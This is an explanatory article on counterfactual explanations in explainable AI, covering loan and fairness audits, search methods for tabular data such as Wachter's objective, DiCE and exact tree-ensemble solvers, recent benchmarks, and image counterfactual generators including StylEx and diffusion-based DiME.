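# Using counterfactual explanations to infer what a classifier has learned

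## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it can show

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input for which a classifier gives a different answer. A classifier takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a paragraph of text, and computes a score for each of several classes. A threshold turns the scores into a decision. People affected by an automated decision can use a counterfactual explanation to see what would have changed the result. Researchers collect many such explanations to work out what a classifier has learned from its training data. Both uses belong to explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people.

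Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a loan applicant aged 32 with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank's model computes a score f(x) from her application x, and the bank lends if f(x) reaches a threshold t. Her score is too low. With $14,000 in the account, and the same age and income, she would have got the loan. That altered application is the counterfactual. Between $4,000 and $14,000, the decision switches at least once. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the decision switches, across every combination of age, income and balance. The applicant now knows one point on the approval side of this boundary. She may assume that $20,000 would also be enough, or that the offer will still stand when she is 34, but neither follows from what the bank told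 her.

A counterfactual is valid if the classifier changes its decision when given the altered input. It is minimal if no smaller change, by some stated measure of distance, would have been enough, and plausible if it resembles inputs that occur in the data. The $14,000 application could be valid without being minimal, since $9,000 might have been enough. The account balance is an attribute, a property of the input that a person can name. An attribute need not be one of the values the model receives. For example, an image classifier receives pixels, while eyeliner and exposure are attributes of the picture.

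### From advice to audit

The idea in its present form came out of a disagreement among lawyers over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Companies also had reasons to keep their models secret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way around both problems. A lender could tell a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough, without revealing how the model works internally. They argued that such a statement helps the person understand the decision, contest it, or act to get a better one. They defined the counterfactual as the smallest change that yields the new score while every other variable is held constant, and wrote the search for it as a formula.

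In 2013, before Wachter and colleagues' work, David Martens and Foster Provost removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages "adult". Computer scientists were also making adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, and Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the computation is essentially the same as for a counterfactual explanation. EU law has since moved closer to their approach. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far different data would have led to a different result.

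The 2017 paper also includes an early audit, in which Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then searched for the smallest change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. For the Black students in their sample, the search changed the exam score and also changed race to white. Since every change adds to the distance, the nearest counterfactual should include a change of race only if that change affects the prediction. The result is therefore evidence that the network's output depended on race for those students. For white students, the search on the same network left race unchanged, so a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged doesn't show whether the classifier uses it.

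Later researchers made the audit the main purpose. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, a system that produces counterfactual images to explain what a classifier has learned, including any bias from its training set, regardless of the true label. These explanations are for someone deciding whether to trust, repair or withdraw the model, rather than for the person in the photograph.

### Fixing the outcome or fixing the change

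Loan advice is outcome-first, meaning that the investigator chooses the decision she wants to see and searches for a small change to the input that produces it. In an attribute-first investigation, she chooses a change to one attribute, makes it in many inputs, and records what happens to the output. Matt Kusner and colleagues' 2017 test of fairness is attribute-first because it requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different race or sex.

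Searching from the outcome is good for discovering attributes because nobody has to list the candidates beforehand, but one counterfactual often changes several attributes together and leaves out others that matter. Choosing the change in advance lets us measure the direction and size of its effect more cleanly, but only for an attribute that someone has already thought of and can alter alone. Many edits also cause off-target changes, meaning changes to attributes other than the intended one.

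In a 2023 audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. For each classifier, they trained generators, models that produce realistic images, to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which version was which, described the differences in their own words. Some of these differences were textbook dermatology, such as darker pigment in the lesion. The dermatologists also noticed that the background skin was often pinker in one of the two images, which more likely reflects lighting or camera settings than disease.

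DeGrave and colleagues then tested the pink tint directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 images in a collection of dermoscopic photographs (taken through a magnifying skin scope) and running the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, and more malignant scores from Scanoma, a phone app. Both directions matched those in the generated pairs. But dermatologists had noted the tint most often in pairs made for a third classifier, SIIM-ISIC (42% of pairs), whereas the fixed shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by up to 0.17. How often an attribute appears in counterfactuals depends not only on the classifier but also on how many images the attribute applies to, the generator and what reviewers notice, so frequency is a poor measure of effect. The colour test was possible because ordinary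 software can shift colour by a set amount. For most of the other attributes on the dermatologists' list, no available technique could reliably make the change without altering something else.

### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose that an investigator has a stack of valid counterfactuals in which the same attribute keeps changing. She might draw any of three conclusions:

1. **About the model:** this classifier's output depends on the attribute.
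2. **About the training data:** the attribute goes with the label in the examples the classifier learned from.
3. **About the world:** the attribute is linked to the outcome itself, by cause or otherwise.

Counterfactuals bear directly on the claim about the model. Altering an input and running the classifier again is an experiment on the classifier, and if only the attribute changed, any change in output is the attribute's effect. One such experiment shows the effect for one input. It takes many to show a learned association, meaning that the output depends regularly on the attribute over a stated population of inputs. The attribute can affect the output even if it has no bearing on the truth. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The trust would vanish if the birthday were different, even though star signs have nothing to do with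 honesty.

Inferring what was in the training data from a counterfactual takes a further step. Classifiers mostly come to depend on attributes that predicted the label in training, but a dependence can also appear on inputs unlike anything in the training set. In the skin cancer audit, DeGrave and colleagues found that ModelDerm treated darker lesions as more benign in dermoscopic images. It could not have learned this pattern from dermoscopic images, because it was trained only on ordinary clinical photographs. An inference about the training data therefore has to be checked against the data itself. Researchers at Google did this after using counterfactual images to study a classifier that predicts patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The images showed that the position of the collarbones affected the prediction. That position also shifts with the angle of the X-ray, which differs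 between outpatients standing up and patients in a hospital bed. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) reports that the team checked the dataset and found that the racial mix differed between the two views in the direction the images had suggested.

Conversely, an attribute may correlate with the label in the data even though the classifier ignores it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, addresses this by examining real examples that don't follow the correlation. If a phrase usually appears in positive reviews, the informative cases are the negative reviews that contain it. A classifier that relies on the phrase will label those reviews positive more often than negative reviews without it.

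Claims about the world need the most support. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate the auditor, who distrusts the model and checks it against a standard, from the scientist, who trusts the model and hopes to learn from it about something else. They complain that researchers often run the two together. Their example is a neural network m that predicts pupils' mathematics grades Y from everything on record about them, X, including their grade in Portuguese, X_p. With squared error as the measure of loss, the best possible predictor returns the average outcome for pupils with given attributes, E[Y | X]. If the network comes close to that, a scientist can recover how the two grades go together:

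E[Y | X_p] ≈ E[m(X) | X_p]

She averages the network's predictions over pupils who have a given Portuguese grade, letting their other attributes vary as they do in reality. A counterfactual instead raises one pupil's Portuguese grade and keeps that pupil's other attributes fixed. If pupils who are good at Portuguese also tend to have educated parents, and the network uses parents' education, the average will reflect their parents' education but the counterfactual will not. Neither figure gives the effect of teaching a pupil better Portuguese. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that, without further assumptions, analysis of a model yields only associations.

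The difference matters in practice even within a single technique. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The version that changes inputs independently of each other worked better for loan applicants who wanted a different decision. The version that accounts for correlations between inputs recovered more of the true factors in a biological problem, at least when the model used few inputs. Advice to applicants can also fail because the correlations in a loan model may not match what causes defaults. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) warns that explanations built on these correlations may recommend changes that have no causal effect.

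### Confounders and shortcuts

A confounder is a factor that influences both an attribute and the outcome, making them correlated even if neither causes the other. A shortcut is an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier was meant to use. Machine learning papers often use the two terms interchangeably. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning.

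A classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird's appearance can do well in training by relying on the background, because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is then a shortcut. The confounder is the bird's own nature, which determines both where it lives and what kind of bird it is. All three claims hold here: the classifier's output depends on the background, the background is correlated with the label in the photographs, and waterbirds do live near water. The claim about the world holds only as an association, since putting a sparrow in front of a lake does not make it a waterbird. If one photographer had signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the others, a classifier might rely just as heavily on the signature. The signature would also be correlated with the label in the data, but not outside that collection. Counterfactuals could look equally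 convincing in both cases.

Whether an attribute counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. Someone classifying birds by habitat would want a model to use the background. A counterfactual can reveal that a classifier relies on an attribute, but a person has to judge whether that is a fault. The judgement is easy for the smile classifier in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), where a counterfactual changes a watermark but not the smile. Some medical cases are harder. Lang and Cole-Lewis' team found that thicker eyeliner went with predictions of low haemoglobin, and the likely confounder is sex.

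### What a counterfactual adds to a heat map

The usual way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the output. It shows where the classifier is sensitive but not what change there would alter the output. For a cat-or-dog classifier, a heat map may highlight the eyes, while a counterfactual can show that enlarging the pupils lowers the probability of "cat". *Explaining in Style* notes that heat maps do badly with size and colour, which have no single location. Most of the influential attributes in the skin cancer audit were also hard to localise, because they overlapped within the lesion or spread across the whole image. DeGrave and colleagues doubt that saliency maps would have revealed them.

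### What to settle before starting

An investigator has to decide exactly which model she is studying, including its weights, input preparation and threshold. Classifiers built for the same job can respond to the same feature in opposite ways. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin pushed some of the five skin cancer classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". One of the five was a rebuilt version of a competition winner, and DeGrave and colleagues did not assume that their findings about it applied to the original.

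An analyst also has to specify which population of inputs a claim covers. Hair on the background skin was typically associated with benign counterfactuals in dermoscopic images, but it could be associated with malignant ones in clinical photographs. The claim that "the model treats hair as a sign of a harmless lesion" is therefore incomplete unless the analyst specifies the kind of image.

The kind of counterfactual an auditor needs depends on the claim she wants to test. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an audit does not need clinically plausible images, because it examines the classifier's decision and not the disease. That is right if she only wants to know whether the output can depend on an attribute. If she wants to know how the classifier treats the patients it will actually be used on, an image that no camera would produce is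 weak evidence, and it is even weaker evidence for a claim about the disease.

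## Finding counterfactuals in tabular data

In a table, each input is a row of values, and most columns are already named attributes, such as income or age. An investigator can therefore change the values directly, without a generator. She still has to decide what counts as a small change, and that decision affects which attributes the search finds.

A made-up loan model with two inputs shows how. It computes the log-odds of repayment, the logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default:

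log-odds = −2 + 0.04 · income + 0.1 · savings

Both amounts are in thousands of dollars. The bank lends if the log-odds of repayment are at least 0, meaning a probability of at least one half. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 4 scores −2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = −0.4, so the bank refuses her. She would reach the decision boundary with 10 more in income, 4 more in savings, or any combination that adds 0.4 to her score. Since there are many valid counterfactuals, the task is to find the nearest one.

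### Wachter's objective

Wachter and colleagues search for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the classifier's score for x′, and y′ is the score the investigator wants, which is 0 in the loan example. The squared difference grows as the score gets further from y′, and the distance d(x, x′) grows with the size of the change to the input. λ sets the weight of the squared difference relative to the distance.

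To compute the distance, they divide the change in each feature k (each column of the table) by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how much a feature varies from person to person. Suppose five people have savings of 1, 3, 6, 11 and 30. The median is 6, their distances from it are 5, 3, 0, 5 and 24, and the median of those distances, 5, is the MAD. It would still be 5 if the richest person had 300. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD puts dollars and years on a common scale, and it makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies widely. If more than half of the people share the same value, the MAD is zero and changes in that feature have to be scaled another way.

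Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce the error on a fixed set of data. The search for a counterfactual works in much the same way, except that the computer holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which measures how the objective would change with a small change in each feature, and moves the features in the direction that lowers the objective. It then raises λ and repeats the process until the score is close enough to the target.

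In the loan example, let the MADs be 10 for income and 5 for savings. At λ = 2, the best x′ is the original application, because any change adds more in distance than it gains in score. At λ = 10, the best x′ has savings of 7 and scores −0.1. At λ = 100, it has savings of 7.9 and scores −0.01. Income stays at 30 throughout. As λ grows, the solution approaches the boundary at 8 but never reaches it, so the investigator needs to accept a small tolerance or aim slightly past the threshold.

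Neural networks bring two further difficulties. The search can get stuck at an x′ that is better than nearby points but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. Gradient steps also treat categories as quantities. Their law school data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and taking the closer counterfactual.

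### How the distance decides which attribute appears

With MADs of 10 for income and 5 for savings, the extra income is a distance of 10/10 = 1.0 and the extra savings are a distance of 4/5 = 0.8. The nearest counterfactual is the one with higher savings, so the bank tells the applicant that her savings were too low. Suppose the bank calculates the MADs from a different group of customers, whose savings vary less, and gets 3 instead of 5 for savings. The distance for the extra savings is then 4/3 = 1.33, so the nearest counterfactual is the one with higher income. The bank now tells the applicant that her income was too low, even though neither she nor the model has changed.

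For a linear model like this one, the search changes whichever feature has the largest product of weight and MAD. That product is 0.4 for income and either 0.5 or 0.3 for savings, depending on which MAD we use. A distance based on squared changes gives a different counterfactual, because two moderate changes then add up to a smaller distance than one large one. If we divide the changes by 10 and 5 as before and square the results, the nearest counterfactual adds about 3.9 to income and 2.4 to savings.

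The same thing happened with the law school network. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search raised the grade average to 8.4, far outside the normal range, and the exam score only to 20.6. With the MAD-scaled distance, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. An analyst who saw only the first result would have thought the network relied mainly on grades.

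The MAD-scaled sum is one of many distance measures in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features, and Gower distance, which can combine numbers and categories. The review notes that the choice of measure significantly affects results.

A single loan counterfactual can omit an attribute that the model uses, just as the white law students' counterfactuals left out race. The applicant who is told only about her savings learns nothing about the effect of her income, though it contributes three times as much to her score as her savings do (1.2 against 0.4). A simple remedy is to hold savings fixed and search again, which produces the income counterfactual. Another is to ask for several different counterfactuals from the start.

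### Searching for a diverse set

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. It minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The loss is small when a counterfactual gets the desired decision y, and the middle term is the average distance from the original input. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)). Its determinant, det(K), is near 0 when some counterfactuals are almost the same and near 1 when all are far apart. Subtracting it from the objective favors sets of counterfactuals that are more spread out.

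For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². In the loan example, the savings counterfactual and the income counterfactual are 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 apart, which gives 0.87. Two counterfactuals that both raise savings, one to 8 and one to 8.5, are only 0.1 apart, which gives 0.17. The first pair reveals both attributes the model uses. (Mothilal and colleagues average the scaled changes instead of adding them, which alters the numbers but not the ranking.)

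DiCE also replaces Wachter's squared error. If the investigator sets the target probability to 1, squared error pushes the input towards certain approval, though it only needs to cross the threshold. DiCE's loss falls to zero once the log-odds reach 1, a probability of about 73%. A DiCE counterfactual can therefore still lie some way inside the approval region. Our applicant would need savings of 18 to bring the loss to zero, but only 8 to be approved. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes in numerical features as long as the decision stays the same.

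Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, using 500 inputs from each. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. On COMPAS, which contains records of US defendants and reoffending, most of the ten counterfactuals from random restarts were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's sets were also more varied, by up to eleven times on one loan dataset, though they lay farther from the original inputs. For one COMPAS defendant, the set included a version in which the person was white and another in which the charge was a misdemeanour instead of a felony, whereas a single counterfactual might have shown only the change in the charge.

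A diverse set of counterfactuals can be hard to interpret because each one may change several attributes at once. For a 22-year-old single woman with a predicted income of $50,000 or less, one DiCE counterfactual changed her education to a master's degree, her marital status to married, her age to 65 and her sex to male. Some of these changes may not have mattered, and the counterfactual does not show which ones did. If the loan model also received the applicant's home state but did not use it, listing different states would make two otherwise identical counterfactuals more diverse, and the clean-up step would not remove the difference because it resets only numerical features. An analyst should therefore undo each change separately and check whether the score moves before listing the attribute as one the model uses.

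### Exact search

The nearest counterfactual contains no unnecessary changes, since removing one would shorten the distance. But most search methods do not guarantee finding the nearest one, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026). Finding a minimal counterfactual and proving that it is minimal requires an exact method.

Exact methods work well for tree ensembles, which are among the most accurate models for tables. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether savings are above 5, to reach a leaf that holds a score, and the ensemble combines the scores from all its trees. Gradient search fails on these models because a small change in savings usually leads to the same leaves and therefore the same score. But an exact method has only finitely many cases to consider. If the trees test only whether savings exceed 5 or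 9, for example, changing savings from 6 to 8 never changes the score.

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, turned the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, use a related technique called constraint programming. Their solver chooses an interval between thresholds for every numerical feature and exactly one leaf in every tree. The intervals must satisfy the tests on the path to each chosen leaf, and the leaves must together produce the desired decision. The solver finds the valid combination closest to the original input and proves that none is closer. With forests of 100 trees, the median time per counterfactual ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with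 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for the integer program.

An audit may need thousands of counterfactuals from one model, in which case it can be faster to do most of the computation in advance. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) divide the input space into boxes inside which the ensemble's decision is constant. The nearest counterfactual is then the nearest point of the nearest box with the desired label. On a breast cancer dataset, the preparation took 557 seconds and finding 1,000 counterfactuals then took 45 seconds, compared with 1,143 seconds for the integer program to find the same 1,000.

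They also tested inexact methods. On the worst of five datasets, a version of DiCE that samples instead of using gradients produced counterfactuals that were on average 4.8 times as far from the input as the nearest one. Overshooting by that much is a serious fault in an audit, because the extra distance may consist of changes that weren't needed to alter the model's prediction. Feature Tweaking, which tries to change the answer of one tree at a time, found no valid counterfactual for 41% to 93% of inputs.

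### Sampling outward from the input

Outside auditors often can't see a model's weights or trees and can only submit inputs and read the decisions. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed an algorithm called Growing Spheres for this situation. It needs neither gradients nor training data, and it has two stages:

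1. **Expand.** The algorithm draws random points in a small ball around the input. If any of them gets a different decision, it halves the radius until none does. It then samples in successive shells, each farther out than the last, until a point with a different decision appears, and keeps the closest such point.
2. **Simplify.** It resets the feature with the smallest change to its original value, then the next smallest, and stops just before the decision would change back.

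Laugel and colleagues tried it on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether news articles would be widely shared. For one article that the forest predicted to be unpopular, the final counterfactual changed only two features, both measures of how often readers had shared related material.

With enough samples, Growing Spheres would give our loan applicant a counterfactual that changes both attributes. It measures straight-line distance, so if we scale income by 10 and savings by 5, it first finds a point close to 3.9 more income and 2.4 more savings. In the second stage it tries to reset income, the smaller change on that scale, but the score drops below 0 again, so both changes stay. With many features, removing the smallest changes first is a rough rule, because a small change in an important feature can matter more than a large change elsewhere. The method also needs many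 queries (Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points per shell), which is a problem if the model's owner charges for each query or limits them.

### Limits on what may change

Investigators usually restrict the search by holding a feature fixed, confining it to a range, or letting it move in only one direction. Age, for example, can only go up, but an ordinary distance function treats a year older and a year younger as equally far away. The usual fix is to assign an infinite distance to the impossible direction, which *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a stopgap.

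Restrictions that make sense for advice can hide what a classifier has learned. Software that gives advice normally holds race fixed, because it is pointless to tell a defendant to change race. An auditor who leaves that setting on will never get a counterfactual that changes race, however heavily the classifier depends on it. She should hold an attribute fixed only when she wants to see what else the classifier responds to.

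The nearest counterfactual may also be implausible, with a combination of values that no real person has. The classifier had no such examples to learn from. To avoid this, an investigator can add a term to the objective that grows as x′ becomes less typical of the data, or set a firm limit on how atypical x′ can be. Parmentier and Vidal showed how to impose such a limit with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that flags a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. When Khouna, Emine and colleagues tested their solver without this limit, between 18% and 96% of its counterfactuals counted as plausible, depending on the dataset. With the limit, all of them did, but the search took longer. On the dataset where 18% had been plausible, the median time rose from 1.6 to 18.5 seconds.

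*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules instead, such as "no Manhattan apartment has ten or more bedrooms". Software can extract such rules from the data. Between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule, depending on the dataset. The method moves each counterfactual that breaks a rule to the nearest row that satisfies them all, then checks whether the classifier still gives the new decision and searches again if it does not. On most datasets, this increased the distance from the original input by less than 10%.

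Plausibility makes counterfactuals harder to interpret, however, because some changes may be there only to make the row realistic. Asael and colleagues illustrate their method with a one-bedroom Manhattan condo of 679 square feet that a classifier values at under $1 million. DiCE's first suggestion changes only the floor area, to 1,750 square feet. This breaks a rule, since condos in the data with more bedrooms and bathrooms are smaller than that. One of the realistic replacements has 1,568 square feet and three bathrooms instead of one. The extra bathrooms might matter to the classifier, or they might be there only to satisfy the rule. Testing the condo with 1,568 square feet and one bathroom would show which is true, even though that row is unrealistic.

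### Recent comparisons

Two benchmarks from 2026 each compare tabular methods under the same conditions, and no method was best overall in either. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods on up to 50 rejected cases per dataset. The table gives its results for a neural network trained on credit data with 20 input columns. CFVAE, in the last row, generates realistic data rows using a second neural network trained on the data.

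| Method | Valid | Columns changed | Distance from the input | Distance from real data | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 s |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 | 6 s |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 s |

Wachter's method produces the counterfactuals closest to the input, but its averages cover only the 70% of cases in which it succeeded. It succeeded every time on a linear model trained on the same data. Growing Spheres changes the fewest columns of the four, and its counterfactuals are the farthest from real data. Across all the methods compared, the average number of columns changed ranged from 1 to 20 for the same network. The number of attributes that appear in a set of counterfactuals therefore reflects the search method at least as much as the classifier.

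*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found a similar trade-off. Wachter's method produced close counterfactuals that may lie where data are sparse, while methods that model the data distribution produced more plausible ones. In this benchmark, DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features, yet on Ahmed and colleagues' credit data it changed about as many columns as Wachter's method. Rankings from one benchmark may not hold on another dataset or with other settings.

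Diversity also has drawbacks. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that more diverse sets tended to be less plausible, especially where features are strongly related. Ahmed and colleagues also used four methods to generate sets of five counterfactuals on German credit data. For a neural network, DiCE's counterfactuals were about four times as far apart as those from a method that starts with real training examples, but they were also about five times as far from the applicant and took 438 seconds to generate instead of 1.2.

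## Generating counterfactual images

A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, three for each pixel, and none of them is an attribute a person would name. An investigator can still run Wachter and colleagues' search on the pixels, but it usually finds a valid counterfactual that looks identical to the original.

Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of an image's 49,152 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. Raising every pixel value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 increases the log-odds by 49,152 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 4.9. That is enough to take a probability from 8% to 92%, yet no viewer would notice the difference. Neural networks are not linear, but similarly small changes, called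 adversarial perturbations, can also flip their predictions. Such a perturbation is evidence that the decision boundary lies close to the image, but it does not show which attribute the classifier uses.

Researchers therefore usually restrict the search to images that a generator can produce. Most generators turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Because generators learn from real photographs, a small change to the code tends to produce another realistic picture, perhaps with a wider smile, rather than faint noise. This restriction alone is not enough. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) warns that so many images satisfy the search that it can easily end in irrelevant changes. The methods below differ mainly in how they narrow the search further.

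### Training a generator to move the score

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, train a generator for one particular classifier. It takes an image x and an amount δ, and produces an altered image x_δ whose score differs by that amount:

f(x_δ) ≈ f(x) + δ

Increasing δ step by step gives a series of pictures that crosses the decision boundary.

The system adds three networks to the classifier. An encoder E compresses the image into a code, and a generator G turns the code back into an image with a given target score. Singla and colleagues divide the scores from 0 to 1 into equal bins (ten if δ is 0.1) and give G the number of the target bin as a second input. A discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs whose scores fall in that bin. Training a generator against a discriminator makes the system a generative adversarial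 network, or GAN.

The generator's training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- **Adversarial loss.** This is high when the discriminator can recognise the generated image.
- **Classifier loss,** D_KL(f(x) + δ ‖ f(x_δ)). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the score is from its target. If the target is 0.8, the loss is 0.19 for an image that scores 0.5, 0.03 for one that scores 0.7, and 0 for one that scores 0.8.
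- **Reconstruction loss,** ‖x − G(E(x), c)‖₁, where c is the bin of the original score. With no change of score requested, the generator should return the original image.
- **Cycle loss,** ‖x − G(E(x_δ), c)‖₁. Encoding the altered image and requesting the original score should also return the original.

The last two losses discourage changes unrelated to the score. Training requires access only to the classifier's scores and gradients.

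The adversarial loss can encourage changes to features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier responds only to smiles, and smiling people in the data wear lipstick more often. Real photographs with high scores then contain more lipstick, so adding lipstick makes a generated image more typical of its bin, even though it doesn't change the score. Singla and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend on the data as well as the classifier, because changes that ignore the data can look unnatural. That is a good reason for a doctor looking at one case, but an auditor cannot tell from the picture whether the smile, the lipstick or both changed the decision. *DISSECT* (2021) adds that the method finds only one way to cross the decision boundary, so an attribute that provides another way may never appear.

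### StylEx

StylEx, the Google system from the first section, produces a separate picture for each attribute. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose layers are controlled by a long list of numbers called style coordinates. One coordinate often controls one visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils. But StyleGAN2 is trained without a classifier, so its coordinates may not cover the details a given classifier uses.

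The developers made three changes. An encoder computes the code from a real image, where StyleGAN2 would start from random noise. They append the classifier's output C(x) to the code, so that the style coordinates can vary with it. They also add a loss that compares the classifier's output before and after reconstruction. If x′ = G(E(x), C(x)) is the reconstructed image, training minimises

L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

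L_adv is the usual adversarial loss, and L_reg keeps the image changing at an even rate as the code changes. L_rec sums the differences between x and x′ in pixels, codes, and LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that uses another trained network's activations. The classifier loss is L_cls = D_KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)).

This method's classifier loss is lowest when the reconstruction gets the same score as the original image, whereas Progressive Exaggeration's is lowest when the score has shifted by the requested amount. Losing details the classifier relies on would change the score, so the generator has to learn to draw them. After training, the investigator creates a counterfactual by changing one style coordinate and regenerating the image, then runs the classifier on it. An automatic search finds the coordinates with the largest effects on the score.

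*Explaining in Style* compares its full system with a reduced one whose generator was trained without the classifier. It measures how often altering up to ten coordinates in each of 1,000 images changed the classifier's decision. For a classifier that detects swelling in the retina, the full system changed the decision on every image and the reduced system on none, because the reduced system generated only healthy-looking retinas. The figures were 91% and 58% for diseased leaves, and 94% and 93% for a person's apparent age. A generator trained without the classifier therefore seems adequate for conspicuous features, but it can miss subtle ones entirely. Even the full system changed only 25% of decisions between cats and dogs with ten coordinates, and needed 40 to reach 94%, because the two animals differ in so many ways.

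For medical images, Lang, Cole-Lewis and colleagues also required the reconstruction to produce activations inside the classifier similar to those from the original image, so their method needs access to the classifier's internals. They trained the generator on the same images as the classifier, which helps the generator draw what the classifier learned from but also exposes it to the same correlations.

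### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Its training blends photographs with random noise ε in increasing amounts:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the photograph disappears. A network learns to reverse this process one step at a time, so it can turn pure noise into a new photograph.

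Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which adds noise only part of the way, to step 60 of 200. It then removes the noise while steering towards the desired decision. At each step, the denoising network predicts a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. DiME shifts the mean to

μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) ∇L, where L = λ_c L_class + λ_p L_perc

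L_class falls as the classifier's probability for the desired class rises, and L_perc grows as the picture departs from the original. (A small extra term penalises differences in pixels.)

Most classifiers learn from clean photographs, so their outputs for half-noised ones are unreliable. DiME gets around this by finishing the denoising on a provisional copy at every step and running the classifier on that clean image, x_t. For one counterfactual, this adds up to about 1,800 passes through the denoising network. Tracing the gradient back through all of them would take too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead use the noise formula, in which a small change to the clean image changes the noisy one by √α_t times as much. This gives the approximation

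∇L with respect to z_t ≈ (1/√α_t) · ∇L with respect to x_t

If the finished picture doesn't change the decision, DiME starts again with a larger λ_c. It tries 8, 10 and 15 before giving up.

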